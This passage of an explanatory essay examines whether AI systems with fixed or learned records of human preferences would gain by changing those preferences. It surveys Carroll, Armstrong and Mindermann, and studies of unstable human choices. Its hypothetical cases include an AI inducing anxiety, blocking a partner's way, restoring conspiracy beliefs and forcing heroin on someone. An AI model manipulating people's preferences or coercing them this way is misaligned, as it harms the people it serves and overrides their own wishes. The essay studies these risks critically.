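However, an AI can also change someone's preferences as a means of satisfying their current ones, because people with different preferences behave differently. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He scores this at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI could make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. That outcome scores 0 by his original preferences, so the AI does it, but it scores −5 by his new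 ones, because he still misses his target and now worries about it.

The AI gains nothing from Charlie's new target itself, but raises it because he drinks more as a result. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is a little implausible, but people often try to change what someone does by changing what they worry about.

Preventing a change can be a means too. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that plays the cooking game Overcooked with a human partner. Every soup needs three onions and one plate, and is worth 25 points. The partner also enjoys some jobs more than others, so his reward at each step is

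the points scored + θ for each onion delivered + (1 − θ) for each plate delivered

Doing a job makes him like it more. Each onion he delivers moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. Suppose he starts at θ = 0, so he enjoys only plates. He wanders into a corner of the kitchen, finds nothing to do there and considers carrying an onion back. This would take little effort and help the score. But it would also raise θ to ½, and he would then want to spend more time on onions and less on plates, which is a loss by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues reason that the robot would therefore try to stop him from delivering the onion, for instance by blocking his way.

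Derek's aversion to poetry, by contrast, is a side effect. The AI would have done just as well if he had loved being a poet. Strictly speaking, Bob's relapses are side effects too, because the AI earns its 100 points for showing him the material, whether or not he believes it.

It may seem odd to say that an AI has an incentive to cause something it gains nothing from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll also co-wrote, defines "incentive" more narrowly. Under its definition, an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training, and the system's intent is a separate matter. In that sense, the AI has an incentive to encourage Derek to write, but none to make him dislike writing.

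Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition deliberately, and illustrate it with an AI whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, the AI has an incentive to influence under this definition, even though its goal has nothing to do with people. Earlier researchers had tried to make AI systems unaware that they could affect people's preferences, because they assumed that accidental changes are usually more innocent than ones a system has a direct reason to make. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some of those researchers had simulated a recommender system for which the assumption appeared to fail. The broader definition is more useful to the person affected, because Derek is equally unhappy whether or not the AI meant to change him.

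A fixed specification thus removes an AI's incentive to change people so that they will approve of the result. The AI can still have an incentive to change them as a means of satisfying their recorded preferences, and it can still change them as a side effect. The examples are deliberately simple and don't show how often real systems would face such choices. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an AI with a correct, fixed record of people's preferences would never gain by a plan that changes them.

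### Would a complete record prevent this?

The fourth premise of the argument for a fixed specification was that the record includes how people feel about being altered. Derek scored life as a poet but not becoming someone who dislikes that life, and Charlie didn't score becoming anxious. A defender of fixed specifications could say that both records were incomplete and that the AI would have behaved better with the missing preferences.

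This is right about Charlie. Making him anxious raises his score by only 1 point, from −1 to 0. If his dislike of the thought of being made anxious takes off 2 points, the plan scores −2, and the AI does better by leaving him alone, which scores −1.

The same addition may not protect Derek. Suppose he dislikes the idea of becoming averse to his own work, and this takes 3 points off every month he spends as a poet. Each of those months still scores 10 − 3 = 7, while a month without poetry scores 0, so the AI still makes him a poet. It would leave him alone only if he minded the change by more than 10 points a month. He probably doesn't mind that much, since he wants to be a poet even if it doesn't make him happy. A complete record makes the AI count the change as a loss, but other gains can outweigh it.

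One could answer that Derek has nothing to complain about, because he knew the drawbacks, thought poetry was worth them, and the AI acted on what he said. People often make such trade-offs, and a friend who helped Derek start writing would not have wronged him. But a friend would presumably listen when he said he wanted to stop, whereas the AI won't, because the record doesn't include wishes he forms later. Even if the trade-off is fair, the AI still changes Derek's preferences, and the argument for a fixed specification was meant to show that it would have no reason to do so.

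A more complete record makes things worse for Bob. If the AI records his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, his feelings about being altered include horror at the idea of losing his beliefs. Recording those feelings gives the AI a further reason to restore his beliefs whenever he abandons them. People's dislike of being altered protects whatever preferences they have when the AI records them, including any that someone else manipulated them into having.

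A preference about one's own preferences is a meta-preference, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can represent one only indirectly. The functions score the AI's actions and changes in the world, but not changes in the person's preferences. In the model, for example, Bob can object to being shown the material, but he can't object separately to becoming someone who believes it. One workaround is to include enough information in the state of the world to reveal the person's preferences, so that scoring changes in the world also covers changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions score preference changes directly may be useful, because it would capture more clearly what makes influence legitimate.

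That would describe Derek's wishes better, but his dislike of the change would still be one number in a sum, and a strong enough ambition could outweigh it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) differs from Carroll and colleagues' suggestion in this respect. It treats a limit on influence as an explicit meta-preference and caps both the total shift in someone's preferences and the shift at any one step, measured against a baseline.

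## Can an AI that predicts people perfectly still misread what they want?

In Derek's and Bob's cases, the AI had a correct record of their preferences. A real AI would have to infer people's preferences, mostly by watching what they do. Even an AI that could predict people perfectly might not know what they want. Stuart Armstrong, who led the paper on uninfluenceable learning, built a model in which the AI behaves well while it knows little about people and harms them once it can predict their reactions.

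### A choice about heroin

Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an online post from 2016, describes an AI with only two possible actions. It can force heroin on a person (F) or not (¬F). The person then responds in one of five ways:

- a++: strongly seek out heroin
- a+: seek out heroin
- a0: be indifferent
- a−: avoid heroin
- a−−: strongly avoid heroin

The responses have almost no effect on anyone's utility, but they are evidence of what the person wants. In this world, someone forced to take heroin will desperately seek more (F → a++), and someone left alone will moderately avoid it (¬F → a−). The AI doesn't know this at first.

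The AI considers utility functions the person might have. Five are simple, ranging from U(++), which strongly favours heroin, to U(−−), which strongly disfavours it. U(++) scores F at 2 and ¬F at −2, U(−) scores them at −1 and 1, and U(−−) scores them at −2 and 2.

The other utility functions are conditional. U(x, y) means that the person feels x about heroin if the AI forces it on them, and y if it doesn't. There are 25 such pairs, but five repeat the simple functions. For example, U(+, +) is the same as U(+). The important one is U(++, −), the utility function of someone who would love heroin after a forced dose but mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise. It gives ¬F a score of 1 and F a score of 2, because under F the person would want heroin and have it.

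Armstrong gives the AI a sensible starting point. Simple functions are likelier than conditional ones, and the AI has a hint that people think heroin is bad, so U(−−) and U(−) get a probability of 0.45 each. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to U(++), the expected utilities would be:

Forcing heroin: 0.45 × (−2 − 1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Not forcing it: 0.45 × (2 + 1) − 0.1 × 2 = 1.15

The AI therefore leaves the person alone.

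To learn from behaviour, the AI also needs an assumption about how utility functions lead to actions. In the model it assumes that people are rational, so someone with U(++, −) will respond with a++ after F and with a− after ¬F.

The table shows what happens as the AI learns more, assuming that each of the 20 conditional functions starts with a probability of 0.004 and that the other three simple functions share the remaining 0.02 equally.

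| What the AI has learned | Utility functions that still fit | Expected utility of F | Expected utility of ¬F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 25 | −1.33 | 1.33 |
| ¬F → a− | U(−), at 97%, and four conditional functions | −0.96 | 1 |
| ¬F → a− and F → a++ | Only U(++, −) | 2 | 1 |

In the last row the AI can predict the person perfectly, and it forces heroin on them.

Throughout, the AI treats the person's utility function as a historical fact that it can't change. It would say that this person has always had U(++, −) and that it is giving them what they want. Its mistake is the assumption of rationality. In Armstrong's correct version, forced heroin overwrites what the person wanted:

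P(a++ | U, F) = 1 for every U

Anyone would crave heroin after being forced to take it, so the craving is not evidence about a person's utility function. An AI that assumed this would leave the person alone. But an AI can't learn this assumption from observation, because models with and without this assumption predict exactly the same behaviour.

### The same function minus 1,000

A commenter on the heroin model objected that it doesn't determine what the AI would do. The person never decides whether the AI will force heroin on them, so they would act exactly the same if their utility function were U(++, −) with 1,000 subtracted from the heroin branch. That function gives F a score of 2 − 1,000 = −998 and ¬F a score of 1, so the AI would refrain. The AI's initial probabilities determine which of the two functions it settles on, and the commenter concluded that its behaviour is undefined.

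*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that choices identify a reward function only up to a term that depends on the state a person is in. An addict's choices, for example, show which options they prefer while addicted, but not how good or bad it is to be an addict.

The commenter proposed a fix for cases where people have some control. Suppose forced heroin always comes with an event X that the person can help or hinder. A rational person will try to cause X if the heroin branch is better for them, and to prevent it if that branch is 1,000 points worse. If they do neither, the AI should treat the branches as about equally good. In the model, that would mean subtracting 1 from the heroin branch's score, so that both actions score 1 and the AI gains nothing by using force.

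Economists have a similar method for people whose utility depends on the state of the world. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes work in which people can influence that state. It also considers experiments in which researchers influence the state, and warns researchers not to lobby a journal editor on behalf of an author who objects to lobbying on ethical grounds. A person might likewise do nothing about X because they dislike the available means.

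Armstrong agreed that an AI needs some way to put utility functions on a common scale before comparing them. But his original setup had the AI estimate the size of a reward from how hard people pursue it, so it would treat a frantic search for heroin as evidence that the heroin branch is worth more. The commenter asked why the search wouldn't instead be evidence that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong conceded the point. The commenter added that an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, and so be harder to satisfy than before.

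Armstrong still thought such an AI would wirehead people. Once someone was addicted, it could ask "is your true reward function r?" and offer heroin in exchange for a yes. If it assumed that people answer rationally, it could obtain evidence for any r. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail too, because r and r − 1,000 would still be indistinguishable.

The commenter is right that the model doesn't prove that the AI would use force. But an AI whose behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of initial probabilities isn't safe either. The repair would probably protect people from forced heroin, because most would resist the injection. It would do less to protect someone from a news feed that gradually changes his tastes. He won't resist a change he hasn't noticed, and the AI would infer from his inaction that he doesn't mind.

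### Love or money?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the problem beyond drugs. In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, believes from his confidence that he has the better hand, and calls to flatter him with a big win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her call.

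Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the AI knows a person's policy π completely, so it can predict everything the person will do. The paper then proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) that produces π when given R, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

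The AI's possible loss is large, as measured by its *regret*, the difference between the best score it could have achieved and the score it did achieve. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule, known as Occam's razor, would help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

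- The person wants nothing, and their planner outputs π anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and their planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do, and their planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Some implausible explanations of a person's behaviour need only a few more symbols than a program that reproduces the behaviour. A believable explanation has to contain much more, including the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable explanation of their choices would have to include the size of these effects. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and their answers can change with the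 order of the questions.

This part of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a believable explanation of human behaviour is complex, but the behaviour itself is complex too. If the brain works by combining something like a planner with something like a reward function, the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might contain the believable explanation, and a search for simple programs would then find it.

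The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Pairing −p with the reward function −R then produces the same behaviour as pairing p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. The same behaviour can therefore be explained as that of someone who is good at getting what they want or someone who is just as good at getting what they hate. The minus signs need not make the second explanation even slightly longer, because engineers often describe a problem as minimising costs, which takes no more symbols than maximising rewards. An AI that found the shortest description and mistook the costs for rewards would pursue everything the person tries to avoid.

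In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong writes that an AI with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that people are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." He sees preferences as an interpretation we place on behaviour. People usually agree about what others want because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which he and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*.

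Even if the mathematical result is correct, there may still be a fact about what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of her reasoning could distinguish love from money. If she was calculating from the cards, she wanted the money. But to use this method on a human brain, researchers would have to know what the brain's parts represent.

### An AI that is 99% right

An AI that has almost identified the right reward function may still override it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can leave a person alone or change them into someone who pursues a different goal. The AI assigns a small probability, ε, to the person's real reward function approving of the new goal once the change has happened.

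Suppose ε is 1% and the man's life scores 10 if the AI leaves him alone. After the change, his life scores 9.9 by his original reward function and 100 by the unlikely one. The expected score of changing him is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.8, so the AI changes him. It does this even though it is 99% sure that he would be worse off, because the new goal is so easy to satisfy that the 1% chance of a large gain outweighs the likely small loss.

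Armstrong's follow-up, *Rationalising humans*, describes a case that doesn't depend on unlikely reward functions. Most people are bad at getting what they want. A woman might score 6 out of a possible 10 on her own reward function, and an AI could raise this to 10 by operating on her brain to make her a perfect maximiser. Armstrong says this would be fine if the function captured everything she cares about. But many people value their identity and don't want to be coerced, and he finds this hard to express as a reward.

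Ordinary software could make a milder version of these mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and conclude that they really like what they bought. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They add that an AI that correctly learns people's irrationalities could use this knowledge to exploit them.

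### Answers since 2025

Recent work hasn't found a way to recover preferences from behaviour alone. Researchers have instead asked which extra evidence or assumptions would be enough.

One approach is to study people when their goals are obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people turn rewards into behaviour from cases where the rewards are known, then applying the result where they aren't. For example, researchers can judge a driver's skill because they know that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Economists do something similar with tennis, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They assume that a professional wants to win the game, and use his serves to infer what he believes about his chances. The method relies on people making the same kinds of mistake whether or not researchers know their goals. It would be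 hard to apply to forced heroin, because someone would first have to decide what the addicts in the examples really want.

An AI could also ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same archive of observations but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however large the archive grows. Direct and reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds, as can experiments or well-founded restrictions on which worlds are possible. But people's statements would not be reliable if the AI offered them heroin for saying yes.

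The comparisons that people make when they train chatbots have a similar weakness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an equation that can be written as

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × difference in reward

Suppose people choose a long answer over a short one 73% of the time (log-odds of about 1). If they have no default and their attention is 1, the long answer is better by 1 point. But if they have the same attention and a default of 2 in favour of long answers, the short answer is better by 1 point, because 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1. We couldn't tell which is true by using a larger model or collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

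The preferences of people who are still learning what to do are harder still to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, an observer can in general discover only the learner's favourite action in each situation. Discovering more requires stronger assumptions, such as *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people choose better options more often according to a fixed formula. The paper acknowledges that this assumption doesn't account for the limits on human rationality.

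A slightly older proposal, from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, addresses those limits directly by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thinking power. This assumption explains many biases as shortcuts, and it would count against the idea that people are experts at getting what they hate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It seems the most promising of these answers, because psychologists can test whether people take such shortcuts. But it wouldn't settle the heroin case by itself, since an addict's craving isn't obviously the result of having too little time to think.

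### Fanatics and yes-men

An AI that ranks outcomes correctly still needs to give them numerical scores. Doubling every score in a person's utility function doesn't change which outcome they like best, so it is harmless while the person stays the same. But when an AI can choose between different people, the choice of scores can affect whom it would want to create.

Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that maximises whichever utility function a person agrees to. Suppose it can make a man care only about stamps and satisfy him to a score of 10, or make him care only about chess and satisfy him to a score of 8. It will choose stamps. If its designers double all the chess scores, satisfying him as a chess fanatic scores 16, and the AI will choose chess. Both versions of the AI would treat someone who already loves chess the same way.

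Armstrong hoped to turn this into a test for manipulation. If a harmless-looking change of scale alters the kind of person the AI tries to create, its goal probably rewards changing people. But he saw that the test fails if the AI can create a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man will endorse whichever goal is easiest to achieve, which makes him useful on almost any scale. The AI would create the same kind of person every time, so it would pass the test.

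Armstrong and colleagues later proved a related theorem about riggable learning, in which an AI can steer the goal it learns. A learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled, for instance by rescaling them, so that the AI would accept a guaranteed loss under all of them to steer the result.

Designers could fix the scale by convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons between answers leave the scale of its model open, and that two reference points are enough to fix it. If the worst life for each fanatic counted as 0 and the best as 10, the AI would have no reason to prefer stamps to chess. It would still prefer either fanatic to an ordinary person it could satisfy only to a score of 6. Choosing the reference points also involves judging how much each person's satisfaction matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement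 Learning For Economics* (2026) warns for a similar reason that maximising a learned reward isn't the same as measuring welfare, although it can produce useful systems.

### Does addiction change the person or the situation?

The heroin model describes an addict in two ways. Either heroin replaced his utility function, or his utility function always had a separate branch for heroin. Armstrong points out in its comments that both descriptions lead to the same predictions. He also gives an innocent example with the same structure, in which someone receives a single sock and then looks for another. Nobody would say the gift had tampered with his mind.

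Another commenter imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Nobody has a reason to start taking it, but anyone who has taken it has a good reason to take more. Their preferences needn't have changed, since they disliked feeling terrible all along.

Some economists describe all changes of taste in this way. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes are stable and the same for everyone. As Mises Daily explains, they treated what looks like a change of taste as a change in "consumption capital", a stock that past consumption builds up. *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015) sets out the version for addiction:

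U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]

Here c is the amount of an addictive good someone consumes at time t, y is the amount of other goods, and S is the stock of "addictive capital". The function u never changes, so an addict has the same preferences as before but a larger S.

Carroll and colleagues keep the preference state θ separate from the state of the world. In their model, forcing heroin on someone would change θ and so count as influence. In the economists' model, it changes S, a fact about the person's situation, so his preferences stay the same.

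The choice of how to record a person's preferences can cancel the benefit of a fixed specification. Suppose a man mildly dislikes heroin before the AI acts. If the AI records this as U(−), forced heroin scores −1. If it records him as U(++, −), meaning he strongly likes heroin once forced to take it and mildly dislikes it otherwise, forced heroin scores 2, the same as under an updating specification. Both records are fixed, and both fit what he does when left alone. A fixed specification therefore protects people only if its designers have correctly decided which changes in preference count as changes of mind.

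No simple rule determines which changes in what someone seeks are changes of preference. Giving a hungry man lunch and forcibly addicting him to heroin both change what he seeks, but most people would say that only the addiction changes his preferences. A rule that counts all such changes, or none, would treat the two cases alike. People distinguish them by judging which kinds of change are acceptable, and behaviour doesn't supply that judgment.

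### Values without a common scale

All these models give each outcome a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this leaves out part of what people value, because some values can't be measured on a common scale. They give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, and may not think them equally good.

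Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*. Unlike a tie, it can persist after a small improvement to one option. If the two countries were equally good, an extra $100 a year would make emigrating better, but someone with a preferential gap can be just as unsure after the offer. A utility function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Someone who has to choose between freedom and security may pick one without thinking it better, so the choice may not reveal how they weigh the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions can at best approximate those preferences. The argument for a fixed specification requires a correct record of people's preferences, so a record with one number per outcome can't fully meet that requirement.

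They suggest several alternatives, including a separate score for each value and a range of scores instead of a single number. Separate scores would change the result for Derek. On a single scale, his dislike of becoming averse to poetry only reduced a month's score from 10 to 7, so the AI still made him a poet. With separate scores, making him a poet gets (10, −3) and leaving him alone gets (0, 0). Neither plan ranks above the other because neither is better on both scores.

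No plan now beats leaving Derek alone, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition the AI no longer has an incentive to influence him. But no plan beats making him a poet either, so nothing in the record stops the AI from doing it. The designers would need a further rule for choosing between the two, such as letting Derek decide.

Separate scores also have a practical drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a full list of comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. They propose that an AI should model how people decide. In their account, people evaluate the options by several distinct values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then choose. People therefore often construct their preferences when they face a choice. Derek may have no settled ranking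 of ambition and contentment until the AI asks him for one, and the way it asks could affect his answer.

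## Are human preferences stable enough to record?

A record of people's preferences can be correct only if people have settled preferences for it to match. If their answers vary from day to day even without AI influencing them, a record made on Monday may be wrong by Friday.

### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how much people's answers to a moral question vary. They asked participants which patient in each hypothetical pair should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient: dependent children, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, drinking before diagnosis, obesity, violent crimes, and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

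Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only them. Sessions averaged about two days apart. Each contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. In one of the harder pairs, Patient A had waited nine years to Patient B's seven and had no convictions, while B had two for violent crimes. But B had four children to A's two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

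For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues measured how often people departed from their own usual answer. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A nine times would score 10%. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair, and was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Some of these departures can't be lasting changes of mind, because the count includes repeats within a single session of about 22 minutes.

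To look for slower changes, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient in 10,000 new pairs, after allowing for agreement by chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

This average conceals large differences between people. The table divides participants by whether they were above or below the median on each measure.

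| Number of people | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steadier | Steadier | They relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| 49 | Steadier | Less steady | They did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| 55 | Less steady | Steadier | They weighed many facts throughout, with little change |
| 153 | Less steady | Less steady | They kept changing how much weight they gave each fact |

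Keswani and colleagues next trained a small neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady people than for the 147 steadiest. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, had a smaller gap of 5 points but made more errors for every group.

They also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least steady people, errors increased over time in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Networks trained on the first session started with an error rate of about 24% for this group, compared with 14% for the steadiest, and the group's rate rose by roughly one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubled. Most of the group's errors were therefore present from the start rather than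 caused by the record ageing.

### Was it change or noise?

Keswani and colleagues argue that the variation in people's answers is more than random noise, because it is related to how they decide. People departed from their usual answer more often when a pair was a close call by their own standards, when they weighed more facts, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

The result about close calls is weak evidence of change. Someone with stable preferences who made occasional mistakes would also make more of them when two patients seemed almost equally deserving. The changes in how people weighed the facts are better evidence, but people who came to rely on a single fact may have worked out what mattered to them, or may just have been tired. An AI should follow their later answers if they were learning and their earlier ones if they were tired.

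Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't settle this, and recommend also collecting people's reasons. But the reasons people give don't always match their choices. When participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, those with the steadiest answers tended to rate more facts as important than their choices reflected.

The study covered only days, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Doctors who allocate real kidneys might have more stable preferences, and changes over a decade might be much larger.

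### Two questions, two rankings

People can also give conflicting answers on the same day if the questions differ. In a *preference reversal*, which psychologists first reported in 1971, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether random error could explain preference reversals. They offered 184 people a risky bet with a 25% chance of £50 and a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12. Each person chose between the bets eight times and valued each bet four times, by moving a slider to the sum of money they considered as good as the bet.

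In total, 117 people usually chose the safer bet but valued the risky one more highly, and only one person did the opposite. Eighty-five of the 117 chose the safer bet all eight times while valuing the risky one at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay. Random errors are very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

Loomes and Pogrebna also inferred how much people valued each bet from their repeated choices between the bet and a sure sum. By this measure, only 13 people had reversals, 12 of them in the usual direction. The average value of the risky bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when people stated it directly.

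Each method gave fairly consistent results on its own. The values people stated for one risky bet correlated strongly with those they stated for a similar one (0.92), but only weakly with the values inferred from their choices (0.17).

Preference reversals are easy to reproduce. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, ran two experiments, one online with 256 people and one in a laboratory with 64, and registered their predictions in advance. When people chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the risky one 60–70% of the time. Showing the other bet on the screen while people set their prices didn't reduce these reversals. Experience reduces them somewhat. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer of them when people first watched the bets being played, but they were still more common than reversals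 in the opposite direction.

An AI that recorded answers to both kinds of question would therefore have two incompatible rankings of the same bets. Designers could restore consistency by counting only choices, but they would need a reason to trust choices more than prices. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which reveals people's true preferences. This is a more serious problem for a fixed specification than gradual change in preferences, because even a record made today would have no single ranking to match.

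### Liking what one has chosen

Making a choice can change what someone prefers. In an experiment the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The rating of the chosen item tends to go up and that of the rejected item tends to go down.

For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences, but in 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a seascape to a portrait but rates both 6 out of 10. She chooses the seascape, and her second ratings are 7 and 5. Her preference may not have changed, since the first ratings could have missed it.

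Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They still found that choosing had a modest effect on preferences, of 0.40 standard deviations, and found no evidence that selective publication explained it. *Constructive Alignment* adds that choosing changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain beforehand.

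The usual explanation, *cognitive dissonance* (the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes), is more disputed. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays, some of them against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse. The laboratories found no significant difference, although people who wrote against their opinions did shift them compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. The cause is uncertain, but an AI that learns preferences by asking people to choose may slightly change the preferences it is recording.

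### Spinach next week, crisps today

People also make plans and abandon them when the moment comes. Economists often describe this with a formula that gives a reward u, due after a delay of t days, a present value of

β × δᵗ × u

An immediate reward keeps its full value, u. The discount factor, δ, and an extra factor, β, both apply to every delayed reward. A β below 1 therefore gives immediate rewards extra weight, which is called *present bias*.

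For example, suppose someone gets 8 points of pleasure from crisps as soon as they eat them, and 10 points of benefit from spinach a day later. If β is 0.75 and δ is 1, a week ahead the crisps are worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 and the spinach 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so they plan to eat spinach. When the meal arrives, the crisps are worth 8 and the spinach is still worth 7.5, so they eat the crisps.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. With a β of 0.94, the person in the example would stick to the spinach. The size of the gap between money and other rewards is in dispute. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, also found present bias on average in 220 estimates from 28 articles. But the estimates varied widely,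 and correcting for selective reporting weakened the difference between the two kinds of reward.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) observed preference reversals among 389 grocery customers in Chicago and Los Angeles who didn't know they were in an experiment. Customers chose from 20 foods for free delivery a week later. The delivery person then unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting baskets in the first place, yet 46% changed something. The new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, and the shift was statistically significant.

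In later weeks, Sadoff and colleagues let customers commit to their plans by giving up the option to swap, and 53% did. But customers who had swapped earlier were less likely to commit (44%) than those who hadn't (60%).

A record of these customers' preferences would depend on when it was made. The typical customer who swapped lost about 5% of the basket's value by the preferences in their advance order, but gained about as much by their preferences at the door.

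### Four reasons for one swap

When a customer swaps spinach for crisps, it could mean several things, and a fixed specification can account for some of them better than others.

| Explanation | Example | What a fixed specification can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She picked the wrong item, or hardly cared which she got | Combine several answers |
| New information | She has read that the spinach is contaminated | Record what she wants food for, and update the facts |
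| Changed situation | Her cooker has broken | Record what she wants in each situation |
| Changed basic preference | She no longer cares about eating healthily | Ignore the change |

*Random error* is the easiest to handle. Suppose she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, as participants did with the least stable kidney pair. If her mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers will match her usual one 94% of the time. But combining answers won't remove an error that the question itself produces. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people valued each bet four times, and their valuations still conflicted with their choices.

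*New information* needn't change a record that describes ends and leaves the means open. The customer wanted spinach for her health, so an AI with a fixed record of her aims can learn that the spinach is contaminated and cancel the order. If designers instead froze her whole preference state, which can include beliefs in Carroll and colleagues' model, the AI would keep serving her as if the spinach were safe.

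To handle a *changed situation*, the record needs conditions, such as "spinach if the cooker works, and crisps if it doesn't". The record then stays fixed while the AI's actions vary with circumstances. Such conditions often matter. *Constructive Alignment* describes how hunger changes the way people judge risks and how long they are willing to wait, and how scarcity makes urgent needs weigh more.

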